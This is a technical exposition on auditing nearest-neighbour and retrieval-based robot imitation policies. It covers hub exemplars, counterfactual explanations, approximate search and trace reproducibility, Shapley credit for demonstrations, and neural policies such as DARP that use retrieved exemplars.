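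The advantage does not need to be large. For uniform data, about a sixth of the variance in squared distance from a given query comes from how far each exemplar is from the centre. Treating the distances as normally distributed, with 100 dimensions, 10,000 exemplars and k = 5, gives these rough expectations for 10,000 queries:

- An exemplar at a typical distance from the centre is retrieved 1.6 times.
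- One that is two standard deviations closer to the centre is retrieved 34 times.
- One that is two standard deviations farther away is retrieved 0.03 times, which in practice means never.

Hubs also depend on the data's effective dimension. Radovanović and colleagues shuffled the values within each feature of their real datasets, which keeps each feature's distribution but destroys the relations between features. For the handwritten digits, the skewness of the counts rose from 0.8 to 5.5. Real data is usually clustered, and its hubs tend to lie near the centres of clusters rather than the centre of the whole dataset. Changing the distance measure rarely removed the hubs. Cosine distance removed them for normally distributed data, but the researchers do not expect that combination in most practical settings.

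### What a hub means for an auditor

An exemplar's appearance in a trace is weaker evidence if it appears in many traces. Suppose a robot drops a glass and the trace includes exemplar C. If C is in 40% of all traces and 42% of those that end in a dropped glass, the auditor learns almost nothing about this accident from its presence. If C is in 2% of all traces and 42% of those that end in a dropped glass, it deserves a close look. The auditor needs a log of both successful and failed actions to make this comparison.

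A faulty hub is serious because many actions draw on it. A reviewer with time for only a hundred of a thousand demonstrations would do well to start with those that have the highest counts.

A high count can also have a harmless cause. If every episode begins with the arm in the same position, recordings of that position are correctly retrieved every time. A robot that stands still for ten seconds while retrieving ten times a second adds 100 to the count of each example it matches, which is a reason to count episodes rather than steps. If the queries that retrieve a hub look alike and call for similar actions, the matches are probably sound. A hub retrieved in unrelated situations is more likely to result from the geometry of the embeddings.

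The opposite of a hub is an antihub, an exemplar that is hardly ever retrieved. Radovanović and colleagues point out that antihubs are far from everything else and can be regarded as outliers. This could matter for safety, because a designer might record a few demonstrations of an emergency, such as a hand reaching under the gripper, and assume that the robot will use them. Such recordings are unusual, so they could easily be antihubs. Traces of everyday actions would never show this, since they list only what the policy retrieved. The designer would have to stage the emergency and check whether the search retrieves the recordings.

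### Which features mattered

Showing a person an exemplar does not show which of its features made it match, even when the match is clear and sensible. Barceló and colleagues therefore study explanations based on the features of the query. The classifiers they study take a vote among the k nearest exemplars, where k is odd and each exemplar is labelled positive or negative. For a robot, the labels could stand for "turns left" and "turns right".

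A counterfactual explanation is a changed input that gets the other label, ideally as close to the original input as possible. The two-exemplar robot turned left, and its counterfactual is the position 14 centimetres away, just across the boundary, where it would have turned right. This is more useful than the name of the exemplar for judging how firm the decision was.

A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values guarantee the label, however the other features change. The full set of features is always a sufficient reason, but an uninformative one. A sufficient reason is minimal if no feature can be dropped from it without losing the guarantee, and minimum if no other sufficient reason has fewer features.

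Barceló and colleagues illustrate the difference with three-bit inputs. The store contains all eight possible inputs. Inputs 011, 101 and 111 are positive, and the other five are negative. With k = 1, the query 000 matches the stored 000 and is classified as negative.

- The third bit is a sufficient reason alone, because every input that ends in 0 is negative.
- The first two bits together are also a sufficient reason, because 000 and 001 are both negative.
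- The first bit alone is not, because 011 is positive, and the second bit alone is not, because 101 is positive.

Both sufficient reasons are minimal, but only the third bit is minimum. The ordinary trace would report exemplar 000 at distance 0, but would not show that one bit was enough.

The example also shows that an explanation can depend on how someone computes it. A simple method starts with all the features and tries removing each one in turn, leaving it out if the rest still guarantee the label. Removing the first bit first leaves the third bit as the reason, while removing the third bit first leaves the first and second bits. Two auditors who remove features in different orders could therefore report correct reasons that have no feature in common.

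The definition of a sufficient reason can also be too strict. In the two-exemplar robot, the only sufficient reason is both coordinates, because even if one is fixed, a large enough change in the other brings the robot closer to the exemplar that records a right turn. With Euclidean distance, Barceló and colleagues let free features take any real value, which for a camera image includes pixels darker than black. A definition limited to possible images could give shorter reasons.

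### A 4 that becomes a 9

Barceló and colleagues give a more realistic example using images of handwritten digits, each with 784 black or white pixels. The store contains 4s and 9s, and the classifier uses one neighbour. It correctly labels a test image as a 4 because the nearest exemplar is a 4. The closest counterfactual differs from the test image in 13 pixels, and its nearest exemplar is a 9.

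The 13 pixels are where the 4 has to change to pass as a 9, so a person can see at a glance what kept it from being one. Comparing the test image with its nearest exemplar would show many small differences in handwriting, most of which didn't affect the label.

Since 13 pixel changes were enough to switch the match from a stored 4 to a stored 9, the 4 was at most 26 pixels closer to the test image than the 9, out of 784. Each change moves the image at most one pixel closer to the 9 and one pixel farther from the 4, so it narrows the gap by at most two.

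A copying policy has many possible actions instead of two labels. When k = 1, this is easy to handle by merging every label except the chosen action into one, as Barceló and colleagues note. An engineer could then ask what would have changed "close the gripper" to any other action. Merging labels this way no longer works when k is 3 or more.

### Which explanations a computer can find

How hard these explanations are to compute depends on the distance measure and k. Barceló and colleagues consider Euclidean distance, L1 distance (which ZIP uses) and Hamming distance (the number of bits that differ).

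| Problem | Euclidean | L1 | Hamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a counterfactual within a given distance? | Polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Is this set a sufficient reason? (k = 1) | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Is this set a sufficient reason? (k = 3 or more) | Polynomial | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason of at most a given size? (k = 1) | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
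| Is there a sufficient reason of at most a given size? (k = 3 or more) | NP-complete | NP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

"Polynomial" means that, for a fixed k, the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the other entries, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder still, because even checking a proposed answer is hard. Finding a minimal sufficient reason is tractable wherever checking one is, because dropping features one at a time only requires repeated checks.

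Euclidean distance is easier to work with than L1 distance because the points equally far from two exemplars form a flat surface. The inputs with a given label therefore fill flat-sided regions, and standard optimisation methods can find the nearest point of each region. With L1 distance, the boundary has bends, and the number of combinations to consider can grow very quickly.

For k = 1 with L1 or Hamming distance, a simple test shows whether a set of features is a sufficient reason. The test keeps the query's values for those features, copies the rest from an exemplar with the opposite label, and checks whether the label changes. If it does not change for any such exemplar, the set is a sufficient reason. With 784 features and 1,000 opposing exemplars, finding a minimal reason takes up to 784,000 searches, so a fast search library was important in the experiments.

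A polynomial-time method can still be impractical. With n stored exemplars, the Euclidean method may have to consider up to n²ᵏ regions, which is more than 10¹³³ for a store the size of the LIBERO policy's (137,000 entries) and k = 13. That policy averages actions instead of voting, so the figure only illustrates the scale. For counterfactuals, Barceló and colleagues show that the exponential dependence on k is probably unavoidable. The number of exemplars behind each action therefore affects both how much computation it takes to explain the action and how many clips a person has to watch.

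Hardness results describe the worst case, and real problems can be easier. Barceló and colleagues tried general-purpose solvers on random bit strings and images of digits, always with k = 1, on a 2020 laptop. They report computing explanations in under two minutes for hundreds of features and thousands of exemplars, although when discussing the experiments they more cautiously say up to a thousand. For Hamming counterfactuals, an integer programming solver scaled much better than a logic-based (SAT) solver, but it used eight threads while the SAT solver used one.

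Two minutes is fast enough for investigating an accident but far too slow for explaining every action as it happens. Larger stores would be a problem particularly for the logic-based method, which needs one constraint for every pair of a positive and a negative exemplar. With 137,000 exemplars split evenly between the two labels, it would need about 4.7 billion constraints.

### From pixels to embeddings

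The digit example works because the classifier compares pixels directly. Changing one pixel changes the distance to an exemplar by at most one, so the smallest change that turns a 4 into a 9 is to pixels where stored 4s and 9s differ. This is why the explanation looks like part of a pen stroke.

A policy that compares embeddings lacks this link. An engineer could apply the same algorithms to the embeddings and learn, for instance, that the robot would have turned right if the 212th number had been 0.3 higher. But nobody knows what that number represents, and there may be no camera image that produces the changed embedding.

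Finding the smallest change in the pixels instead requires searching through the encoder. The boundary between two exemplars is flat in embedding space but generally curved in image space, so the guarantees for Euclidean distance no longer apply. The result may also be uninformative, because small, carefully chosen changes across a whole image can greatly alter a network's output. The smallest change that flips the match may well be a faint pattern that no person would notice.

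A practical compromise is to use larger features that people can name, such as the red shelf, the cup and the gripper. An engineer could keep the cup and gripper unchanged, replace the shelf with what other recordings show in its place, and run the search again after each replacement. If the match stays the same every time, the shelf probably did not matter. This does not establish a sufficient reason, because the test covers only the replacements the engineer tried. The shortcut for checking a sufficient reason does not apply here, since it relies on a distance that adds up feature by feature and the encoder mixes the features together.

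## What happens to a trace as the store grows

Designers enlarge a store because it usually makes the policy better. *How Much of Your VLA Is kNN* measured this on LIBERO by giving its 91.7% policy only part of the 1,693 demonstrations, which together supply about 137,000 exemplars:

| Share of demonstrations | Success, all 40 tasks | Success, ten longest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77.4% | 48.6% |
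| 25% | 82.6% | 56.4% |
| 50% | 88.5% | 72.6% |
| 100% | 91.7% | 81.4% |

Using all of the demonstrations instead of half added 3.2 points overall but 8.8 on the longest tasks, where the store may still be too small. The top row may exaggerate the effect of size. A tenth of the demonstrations is about four per task, but the policy combines 13 exemplars, each from a different demonstration. If the researchers kept that number at 13, at least nine exemplars had to come from other tasks.

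Adding exemplars also brings closer matches, though the gain can be slow. In data with ten effective dimensions, a store ten times as large brings the nearest exemplar only about 21% closer, while anyone reviewing the store has ten times as much to watch.

### When "nearest" is only probably true

An exact search compares the query with every exemplar, so the computation grows in proportion to the store. For LIBERO that means roughly a billion subtractions per query, which a graphics card can do in milliseconds. But a fleet of robots that recorded a thousand hours at ten frames per second would have 36 million exemplars, and its designers would probably use approximate search, which skips most of the comparisons and sometimes misses a close exemplar.

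The usual measure of an approximate search is its recall, the share of the true k nearest exemplars that it finds. If a copying policy uses a search with 95% recall, it will copy an exemplar other than the nearest about ten times in 200 retrievals. The log still has the correct source for those ten actions, because the robot did copy the recorded exemplar. If the log also records that exemplar as the nearest, it is wrong, and nothing in the entry reveals the error. *Exact and Deterministic Patch Descriptor Retrieval via Hierarchical Normalization* (2026) calls such errors silent, since the result may look correct.

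When a policy combines 13 exemplars, the search has more chances to miss one. If misses were independent, a search with 95% recall would find all 13 only 51% of the time. Misses probably cluster in difficult queries, so the search would find all 13 more often than that, but would miss several in the remaining cases.

Explanations of why an exemplar was selected also become less reliable, because they depend on the runner-up. If the chosen exemplar is at distance 1.00 and the search misses one at 1.02, the log may show a runner-up at 1.15, which makes a near-tie look like a clear choice. An engineer can estimate how often this happens by running an exact search offline on a sample of logged queries.

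### How a graph index searches

One widely used index is HNSW (Hierarchical Navigable Small World), which Malkov and Yashunin (2016), in *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search using Hierarchical Navigable Small World graphs*, designed so that search time would grow only with the logarithm of the store's size. It links each exemplar to a limited number of others and arranges them in layers. The bottom layer contains every exemplar. Each higher layer contains a random selection from the layer below, so its links cover longer distances. A search takes these steps:

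1. It starts at a fixed exemplar in the top layer.
2. It moves to the linked exemplar closest to the query, and repeats this until no link leads any closer.
3. It drops to the next layer and continues from the same exemplar.
4. In the bottom layer, it keeps a list of the closest exemplars found so far, up to a number called ef, and follows their links, nearest first. It stops when the next exemplar to explore is farther away than everything on the list.

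The search can miss the nearest exemplar. Suppose it enters the bottom layer at exemplar P, at distance 5.0 from the query. P has links to Q, at distance 1.3 from the query, and R, at distance 3.0. The nearest exemplar, S, is at distance 1.0 but is linked only to R. With ef = 1, the search moves to Q, finds nothing closer among Q's links and returns Q. With ef = 2, it also keeps R on the list, follows R's link and finds S.

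A higher ef improves recall but slows the search. *Exact and Deterministic Patch Descriptor Retrieval via Hierarchical Normalization* reports that recall at ef = 50 dropped to about 94% on 500,000 synthetic points, and that full recall needs a higher ef as the store grows. If a designer sets ef once and keeps adding demonstrations, the log may name the wrong demonstration as nearest more and more often.

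The distance concentration described in the previous section makes this worse. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) tested HNSW and IVF, an index that sorts exemplars into clusters and searches only the clusters closest to the query. With fixed settings, both lost recall in higher dimensions when the stored points lacked contrast, even though each IVF search covered a quarter of the clusters.

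### Repeating a search

When HNSW builds its graph, it uses random numbers to decide how many layers each exemplar belongs to. Someone who has kept the finished index, the value of ef and the query's embedding can normally repeat a search without knowing those numbers. Rebuilding the index requires the exemplars, their insertion order, the build settings and the random seed.

Malkov and Yashunin wrote that insertion order alters performance only slightly, and that the random layers make shuffling unnecessary. *Modular and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbors Search with Vectorium and kANNolo* (2026) argues instead that HNSW's guarantees assume a random insertion order. Shuffling before insertion raised accuracy by 1.98 points on average for one dataset, but by only 0.12 for another that had no particular order to begin with. Robot recordings are highly ordered because consecutive frames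 are nearly alike, so it would be sensible to shuffle them and save the shuffled order.

Computers also round decimal numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different distance and reverse a near-tie. *Valori* (2025) describes a memory system that avoids this by computing distances with integers. The system also inserts exemplars in order of their ID and starts every search from the first one, which makes an approximate search fully repeatable.

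Ordinary software can also give repeatable results if someone controls the settings. In *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, Wang, Tallent and colleagues (2025) built several kinds of index five times each with fixed seeds and got identical results, even with the data spread over four machines. The single-machine tests reused saved embeddings, so they excluded any variation from computing the embeddings again. In a separate test, computing embeddings with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers shifted them slightly. A trace should therefore record the precision, because even a small shift can change which stored example is nearest when two are almost equally close.

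When exemplars are read from disk, the same query may not always produce the same trace. *RaBitQ-SSD* (2026) describes a system in which the order in which disk reads finish can affect which neighbours the search returns. Recall still stayed between 90.05% and 90.69% over eight runs of the same queries, so steady recall does not show that individual traces are repeatable.

In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, Suzuki (2026) took a stricter approach with a system that checks medical device documents. For each question, the system first narrows the search to documents about the relevant device, then scores every passage in them exactly. It also saves a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, at every stage, so that users can compare runs and find where a difference began. The outputs were identical across reruns and across machines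 with the same model of graphics card, but they changed on a different model of card, so Suzuki argues that the record should include the hardware.

A robot that follows instructions could narrow its search in the same way. When the LIBERO policy searched only demonstrations of the instructed task, its success rate was 91.9%, practically the same as before. This restriction leaves about 3,400 exemplars per query, few enough to search exactly even on modest hardware.

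### A store that has grown since

But repeating an old search after the store has grown can return different results. Wang, Tallent and colleagues started with about 7,920 documents, recorded the top 50 results for each of 100 queries, then added about 1,980 documents and searched again. On average, about 80% of the old results were still in the top 50, in the same order as before.

Even a perfect search should produce both findings. The original documents made up 80% of the enlarged collection, so the new ones, if similar, should take about a fifth of the places in the results. The order of the old results stayed the same because adding a document doesn't change the distance between a query and any other document.

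If a copying policy's store grows from n to N demonstrations and the new ones resemble the old, the original nearest exemplar is still the nearest with probability n/N. After the store doubles, an investigator who repeats a search will get a different exemplar about half the time, even though the original trace was correct. To check the old trace, the investigator needs the store as it was when the robot acted.

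### Near-duplicates and leave-one-out credit

As a store grows, more of its exemplars resemble one another, which makes the dependence question harder to answer. Suppose the two-exemplar robot gets a third exemplar, A2, recorded at (1.01, 0) with the same left turn as A. The robot at (0, 0) still copies A, and B is still a right turn at distance 1.2.

To compute leave-one-out credit, an engineer deletes one exemplar, presents the query again and measures how much the outcome changes. If A is deleted, the robot copies A2 and still turns left. Deleting only A2 or only B doesn't change the turn either. All three exemplars therefore get zero credit, even though deleting both A and A2 would have made the robot turn right.

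For a copying policy, an engineer can easily find out how many exemplars to delete to change an action. The engineer goes down the list from nearest to farthest until an exemplar records a different action, and must delete every exemplar before it. Here that means two exemplars, but in a dense store it could mean hundreds. This also matters to a person who asks for a recording to be removed, because the robot may still do exactly what that recording showed.

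Deleting a single frame is a particularly weak test. The LIBERO store contains every second frame of each demonstration, or about 81 frames, so the neighbouring frame will usually supply almost the same action. Deleting the whole demonstration is a better test, but about 41 others for the same task remain. Removing half of all demonstrations lowered success by 3.2 points, an average of less than 0.004 points per demonstration. A demonstration can still be crucial in a rare situation, but this average would hide it.

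### Sharing credit among exemplars

The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, avoids giving zero to every duplicate. An exemplar's Shapley value is the average improvement it brings when exemplars are added to an empty store one at a time in random order. In *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) wanted to use it to divide payments among people who contribute data, such as hospital patients.

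A direct calculation has to consider every possible subset of the store, and the number of subsets doubles with each exemplar. Jia and colleagues found a shortcut for nearest-neighbour classifiers that give every neighbour an equal vote. They score a store by the share of the k nearest exemplars that have the right label. Number the N exemplars from nearest to farthest, and let mᵢ be 1 if exemplar i has the right label (or action) and 0 if not. When N is at least k, the credits are

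s_N = m_N / N

sᵢ = sᵢ₊₁ + [(mᵢ − mᵢ₊₁) / k] × [min(k, i) / i]

The calculation starts with the farthest exemplar and works inwards. For the robot, k = 1 and the order is A, A2, B. If the left turn was right, the first two match and the third does not:

- B gets s₃ = 0/3 = 0.
- A2 gets s₂ = 0 + (1 − 0) × 1/2 = 0.5.
- A gets s₁ = 0.5 + (1 − 1) × 1 = 0.5.

This agrees with what happens when examples join the store in random order. Whichever of A and A2 joins first makes the robot turn left, and each is equally likely to join first. The credits add up to 1, the score of the full store.

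The Shapley value gives A and A2 equal credit although the robot copied A and never used A2, so it does not identify the source of the action. The credit also becomes diluted as the store grows. If the hundred nearest exemplars all match and the rest do not, each of the hundred gets 0.01, including the one the robot copied.

The credits also depend on which action an auditor treats as correct, and the auditor can't determine that from a trace. If the auditor decides the robot should have turned right, A and A2 get negative credit and B gets positive credit, even though B had no effect on the robot's action. If the auditor uses the robot's own action as the reference, the credits show which exemplars supported that action, whether or not it was a good one.

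Even the treatment of an empty store affects the result. Jia and colleagues give it a score of zero. Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*, give it the score of a random guess, which is 1/2 when there are two possible actions. They also correct the score for stores with fewer than k exemplars, where the original counts the missing neighbours as wrong. Their version was better at finding mislabelled data in most of their tests. The four ways of assigning credit give these results for the same robot:

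| Exemplar | Leave-one-out | Shapley, left is right action | Shapley, right is right action | Wang and Jia, left is right action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1/2 | −1/6 | 1/3 |
| A2 | 0 | 1/2 | −1/6 | 1/3 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | −1/6 |

B's credit can be zero, positive or negative, even though its distance and recorded action stay the same. An audit that reports such credits has to state the scoring rule too.

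The shortcut is fast because most of the computation is sorting the exemplars by distance. Jia and colleagues ran it on up to ten million data points and showed that the 100 nearest exemplars are enough to compute every credit to within 0.01. Distance-based weights, like those in VINN, remove this speed advantage. Their exact method for weighted neighbours takes time proportional to Nᵏ, which is more than 10⁶⁶ for 137,000 exemplars and k = 13. Jia and colleagues suggest estimating the credits by random sampling instead, and *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2024) develops the weighted case further.

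For robots, credit per demonstration is usually more useful than credit per frame. It is also easy to calculate when k = 1, because only the frame nearest to the query in each demonstration can matter. An engineer can keep just that frame from each demonstration and apply the same shortcut.

### Credit over a sequence of actions

Shapley credits for separate queries can be added up over an episode, but the totals depend on how long each part of the task took. Suppose a robot waits for three steps and then grasps a cup. One demonstration gets a credit of 0.5 at each waiting step and nothing for the grasp, while another gets 1.0 for the grasp. The first demonstration's total is 1.5 and the second's is 1.0, although the grasp decided whether the robot succeeded.

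The sum also treats the queries as fixed, although removing a demonstration can change all the later searches, as it can with ZIP. The summed credits therefore describe how the store supported the actions on the path the robot took, not how much a demonstration contributed to the final outcome.

Crediting demonstrations for the outcome requires a different score, such as whether the robot completes the task with a given subset of them. The shortcut doesn't work for that score, because each subset needs its own episode. Even the roughly 42 demonstrations of a single LIBERO task have more than four trillion subsets. An engineer could sample some of these subsets in simulation, but would need many episodes to reliably estimate one demonstration's credit.

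### Keeping only the exemplars near a boundary

Another response to a large store is to shrink it. Methods for shrinking the stores of nearest-neighbour classifiers go back at least to the early 1970s. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Keeping Minimal Experience to Achieve Efficient Interpretable Policy Distillation*, applied the idea to policies. They trained a neural network to play a simple game and recorded what it did in each situation. They replaced the network with a copying policy that kept only the records near a decision boundary, where the best-matching action changes.

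Their method tests each exemplar by finding the nearest one with a different action. If another exemplar with the same action as the tested one is closer to that neighbour, the method discards the tested exemplar. Suppose the robot moves along a line and has recorded left turns at 0, 1, 2 and 3 and right turns at 5, 6 and 7. For the left turn at 0, the nearest right turn is at 5, and the left turn at 3 is closer to it, so the method discards 0. After testing all the exemplars, it keeps only those at 3 and 5. The boundary between left and right is still at 4, so every action stays the same.

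The method kept between 1.4% and 19.1% of 10,000 records, depending on the game. Liu and colleagues report almost no loss of reward in three of the four games and an acceptable loss in Flappy Bird. But they compared their policy with decision trees, not with a copying policy that used all the records, so the results do not show how many actions changed because records were discarded.

They also argue that discarding interior exemplars cannot affect a nearest-neighbour policy. This is true in one dimension but not in general. Suppose the store contains left turns at (0, 0) and (0, 3) and a right turn at (2, 0). The method discards (0, 3) because (0, 0) is closer to the right turn. A robot at (1.2, 3.5) would have copied the discarded left turn, which was 1.3 away. Now the right turn is slightly closer than the remaining left turn (3.59 compared with 3.70), so the robot turns right.

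A person can inspect 140 records much more easily than 10,000, and the 140 are likely to include errors. A mistaken right turn surrounded by left turns creates its own small boundary, so the method keeps it. Deleting an exemplar is also more likely to change an action when there are fewer duplicates, which makes leave-one-out tests more informative.

However, the exemplars that remain may be poor illustrations of what the robot normally does. On the line, a robot at 0 originally copied an exemplar recorded at exactly that position. After condensing, it copies the one at 3, the left turn in the store closest to the boundary. The trace is correct about both the action and its source, but a person who looks up the exemplar sees a situation where the expert was close to turning right. Other methods keep exemplars from the middle of each group, which would show a more typical case but move the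 boundary.

Condensing also affects any rule against acting when the nearest exemplar is too far away. The robot at 0 is in a familiar position, but its nearest exemplar is now at a distance of 3 instead of 0. A threshold chosen for the full store, like the one in the Action Lookup Table, could flag this position as out-of-distribution. If storage allows, a designer can avoid both problems by letting the robot search the full store and giving reviewers the condensed one to check first.

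## Neural policies that take retrieved exemplars as input

Some policies feed the retrieved exemplars to a trained network, which computes the action, instead of combining them by a fixed formula such as a weighted average. The program can still log exactly which exemplars it retrieved, but the log doesn't show whether the network followed an exemplar closely, used it only as a point of comparison or ignored it.

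The dependence question therefore needs an experiment. In a swap test, an engineer presents the same query again with one retrieved exemplar changed and everything else held fixed, including the network's weights. The result is the distance between the two actions:

change = ‖π(q, R) − π(q, R′)‖

Here π is the policy, q is the query, R is the original set of exemplars and R′ is the altered set. Deleting an exemplar and letting the next nearest take its place tests whether that exemplar mattered given the alternatives in the store. Editing only its recorded action tests whether the network uses what the expert did. Substituting something unrelated is riskier, because a network that never saw such a combination in training may behave erratically.

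The network is usually also trained on the exemplars. A swap test leaves its weights fixed, so the test misses whatever the network learned from the exemplars during training.

### Neighbours and differences in, action out

Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning*, describe a policy called DARP. It retrieves the k stored states nearest to the current state, comparing recent history as well as the present moment. For each neighbour, a network f takes the stored state sᵢ, the expert's action aᵢ and the difference between the stored state and the current state s_q, and outputs a candidate action. The policy then averages the candidates:

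â = (1/k) Σᵢ f(sᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ − s_q)

Training adjusts f until these averages match the expert's actions.

Suppose the two-exemplar robot used DARP with k = 2, and the network gave a candidate of −0.9 for A and −0.7 for B. The robot would turn left at −0.8. B records a right turn, but its candidate is a left turn, perhaps because the network has learned that a robot 1.2 metres from B's position should do something else. A trace should therefore list the candidates as well as the exemplars and their distances, since without them it would wrongly suggest that B contributed a right turn.

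Now suppose the engineer changes B's recorded action from +1 to −1, and B's candidate moves only from −0.70 to −0.72. The robot's action changes by 0.01, so it hardly depends on what the expert did at B. The design allows this because the network can recover the current state by subtracting the difference from the stored state, and could then compute an action that barely depends on the recorded one.

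Pfeifer and colleagues' ablations suggest that something like this happens to a degree. On Stack, a simulated task in which a robot arm places one cube on another, leaving out the neighbours' actions had only a modest effect, while replacing the difference vectors reduced performance much more. Random neighbours also worked poorly, so the choice of neighbours matters even if their recorded actions matter less. Like the LIBERO ablations, these averages cannot explain a particular movement.

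On Stack, the policy did best with about 500 neighbours out of 4,200 stored states, so testing one exemplar at a time would reveal almost nothing. If all candidates lie between −1 and 1, replacing one neighbour can move the average by at most 2/500, or 0.004. The engineer would have to swap a group, such as all the neighbours from one demonstration. Using fewer neighbours would give each one more influence, but with few neighbours DARP did worse than an ordinary network.

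With suitable settings, it did much better than one. The table compares it with behaviour cloning, which trains a network to map states directly to the expert's actions.

| Task | Behaviour cloning | DARP |
|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 54% | 85% |
| Close a microwave door | 29% | 45% |
| Turn off a stove | 28% | 43% |
| Stack two cubes | 47% | 72% |
| Thread a needle-like tool through a ring | 37% | 63% |
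| Put a block on a square peg | 46% | 62% |
| Screw on a table leg (real robot) | 44% | 92% |

Each simulated figure comes from 100 trials, and the real one from 50. When the researchers replaced exact positions with embeddings of camera images on three of the simulated tasks, DARP's lead grew to between 31 and 38 points. A copying policy scored lowest of all the methods on four simulated walking tasks. On one of them, which involves a hopping robot, it scored 712, compared with 1,704 for a weighted average, 2,314 for behaviour cloning and 3,546 for DARP.

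DARP also succeeded in 57% of trials in a maze where nearby positions can require opposite actions, compared with 25% for behaviour cloning. On PushT it scored 70 against 48, but the version used there replaced the plain average of candidates with a second network. The action is then no longer a simple sum of candidates, so the trace loses its only exact breakdown of the action.

A large distance between the current state and its retrieved neighbours may be less worrying in a DARP trace than in the trace of a policy that copies stored actions. Pfeifer and colleagues examined six runs in which behaviour cloning failed and DARP succeeded. Where the two began to diverge, the current state was rarer than 99% of the training states, but its differences from its neighbours were similar to those seen in training. Six runs are a small sample, but they fit the idea that the network learns how to correct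 for a difference and can reuse the correction in an unfamiliar state.

### A limit on how far the network can depart

A DARP trace places no limit on what the network does with the exemplars. Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Consistent Neural Networks for Imitation Learning*, had earlier built such a limit into the formula for the action. Their policy keeps a subset of the recorded states, called memories, and mixes the nearest memory's action with a network's output:

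f(x) = e^(−λd) a + (1 − e^(−λd)) L σ(x)

Here a is the action recorded at the nearest memory, d is the distance to that memory, and σ(x) is the network's output after a function limits it to between −1 and 1. Actions lie between −L and L. λ controls how quickly the network's influence grows with distance. At λ = 0 the policy copies the nearest memory, and at very large λ it is almost an ordinary network.

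Since both a and Lσ(x) lie between −L and L, they differ by at most 2L, and so

|f(x) − a| ≤ 2L (1 − e^(−λd))

Sridhar and colleagues prove a similar bound on how far apart two networks with the same memories can be. The version above follows directly from their formula and is more useful to someone reading a trace. With their default settings, L = 1 and λ = 0.1, it gives these limits:

| Distance to nearest memory | Weight of the memory | Largest possible departure from its action |
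|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.19 |
| 5 | 61% | 0.79 |
| 10 | 37% | 1.26 |
| 30 | 5% | 1.90 |

If the two-exemplar robot used this policy, its nearest memory would be A, a left turn (−1) at distance 1.0. The output would lie between −1 and −0.81 whatever the network computed, so a reader who knows the formula could be sure from the trace alone that the robot turned sharply left. Beyond a distance of about 6.9, the network has enough weight to turn the robot right, so the reader could no longer be sure of the direction from the trace alone.

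The limit doesn't measure whether A was a suitable memory to follow, and it weakens when the nearest memory is far away. In one driving simulation, the policy compared embeddings of 512 numbers. If each number has a standard deviation of 1, two random embeddings are typically about 32 apart, and at that distance the limit is 1.92 out of a maximum of 2. The nearest memory should be much closer than a random one, but the reader has to check the logged distance. The reader also has to know λ to trace the action. Sridhar and colleagues tried values up to 100, and with λ = 10 a memory at distance 0.5 has less than 1% of the weight.

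A clustering algorithm picks memories that are spread over the data, by default keeping 10% of the recorded states, so the nearest memory may not be the nearest recorded state. The network learns from the other states. On a task where a simulated hand turns a pen, with 25 human demonstrations, the policy scored 3,285, compared with 1,982 for copying the action from the nearest recorded state and 1,845 for an ordinary network.

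An engineer can do the swap test for this policy by hand. Changing A's recorded action from −1 to +1 moves the output by 2 × e^(−0.1), or 1.81. Deleting A makes B the nearest memory and also moves the output by about 1.8. The network's own output σ(x) stays the same in both cases because it depends only on the robot's state and the fixed weights.

### Scoring an input against a few prototypes

Other designs reduce the store to a handful of examples. Kenny and colleagues (2023) described a policy that scores its input against a few chosen examples, called prototypes. A simple version has an encoder that compares the input x with each prototype pⱼ and adds up the similarities with fixed weights:

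score(action) = Σⱼ w(action, j) × sim(x, pⱼ)

The policy takes the action with the highest score. Suppose one prototype shows a gap on the left and another a gap on the right, and each has weight 1 for the turn toward its gap and 0 for the other turn. If the current input's similarities to them are 0.8 and 0.6, the robot turns left. The swap test again takes only arithmetic. Removing the first prototype lowers the left turn's score to 0, so the robot turns right.

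Every trace from such a policy lists the same prototypes, and only their similarity scores vary. A reviewer can study all the prototypes in advance, which is impossible with 137,000 exemplars. As with other learned encoders, though, a prototype's picture may not show why it matched. An engineer could test this by replacing the prototype with another picture that people consider equivalent. If the scores change a lot, the picture is a poor guide to the policy's behaviour. User studies are still needed to find out whether prototypes help people understand a policy.

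### Demonstrations in a robot's context

Large models can also take exemplars in their context, alongside the current observation. *Similar Is Not Useful* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied a vision-language-action model that does this on LIBERO. At each step, the program searches a pool of 20 demonstrations of the current task for the four frames most similar to the current camera image. It places these frames and their recorded actions before the observation, and the model outputs an action.

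The researchers modified the program so that they could change the pool without changing the model's weights. When they replaced a task's demonstrations with those of a different task, the success rate fell from 87.9% to 1.7% on 12 tasks that the model had been trained on with this kind of context, and from 26.2% to 0.6% on eight others. The model clearly depended on its pool, but the test replaced everything in the pool at once, so it does not show which demonstrations mattered.

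To find out, they drew 60 random pools of five demonstrations for each task and ran the robot ten times with each pool. They then used regression to give every demonstration a utility score, which is high if pools that include it tend to succeed more often than pools that do not. They compared four ways of choosing five demonstrations, using starting positions not used in the scoring. Each figure below covers 760 episodes on 19 tasks.

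| Five demonstrations in the pool | Success |
|---|---|
| Highest utility | 66.4% |
| Most similar to the starting scene | 55.7% |
| Random | 55.5% |
| Lowest utility | 43.8% |

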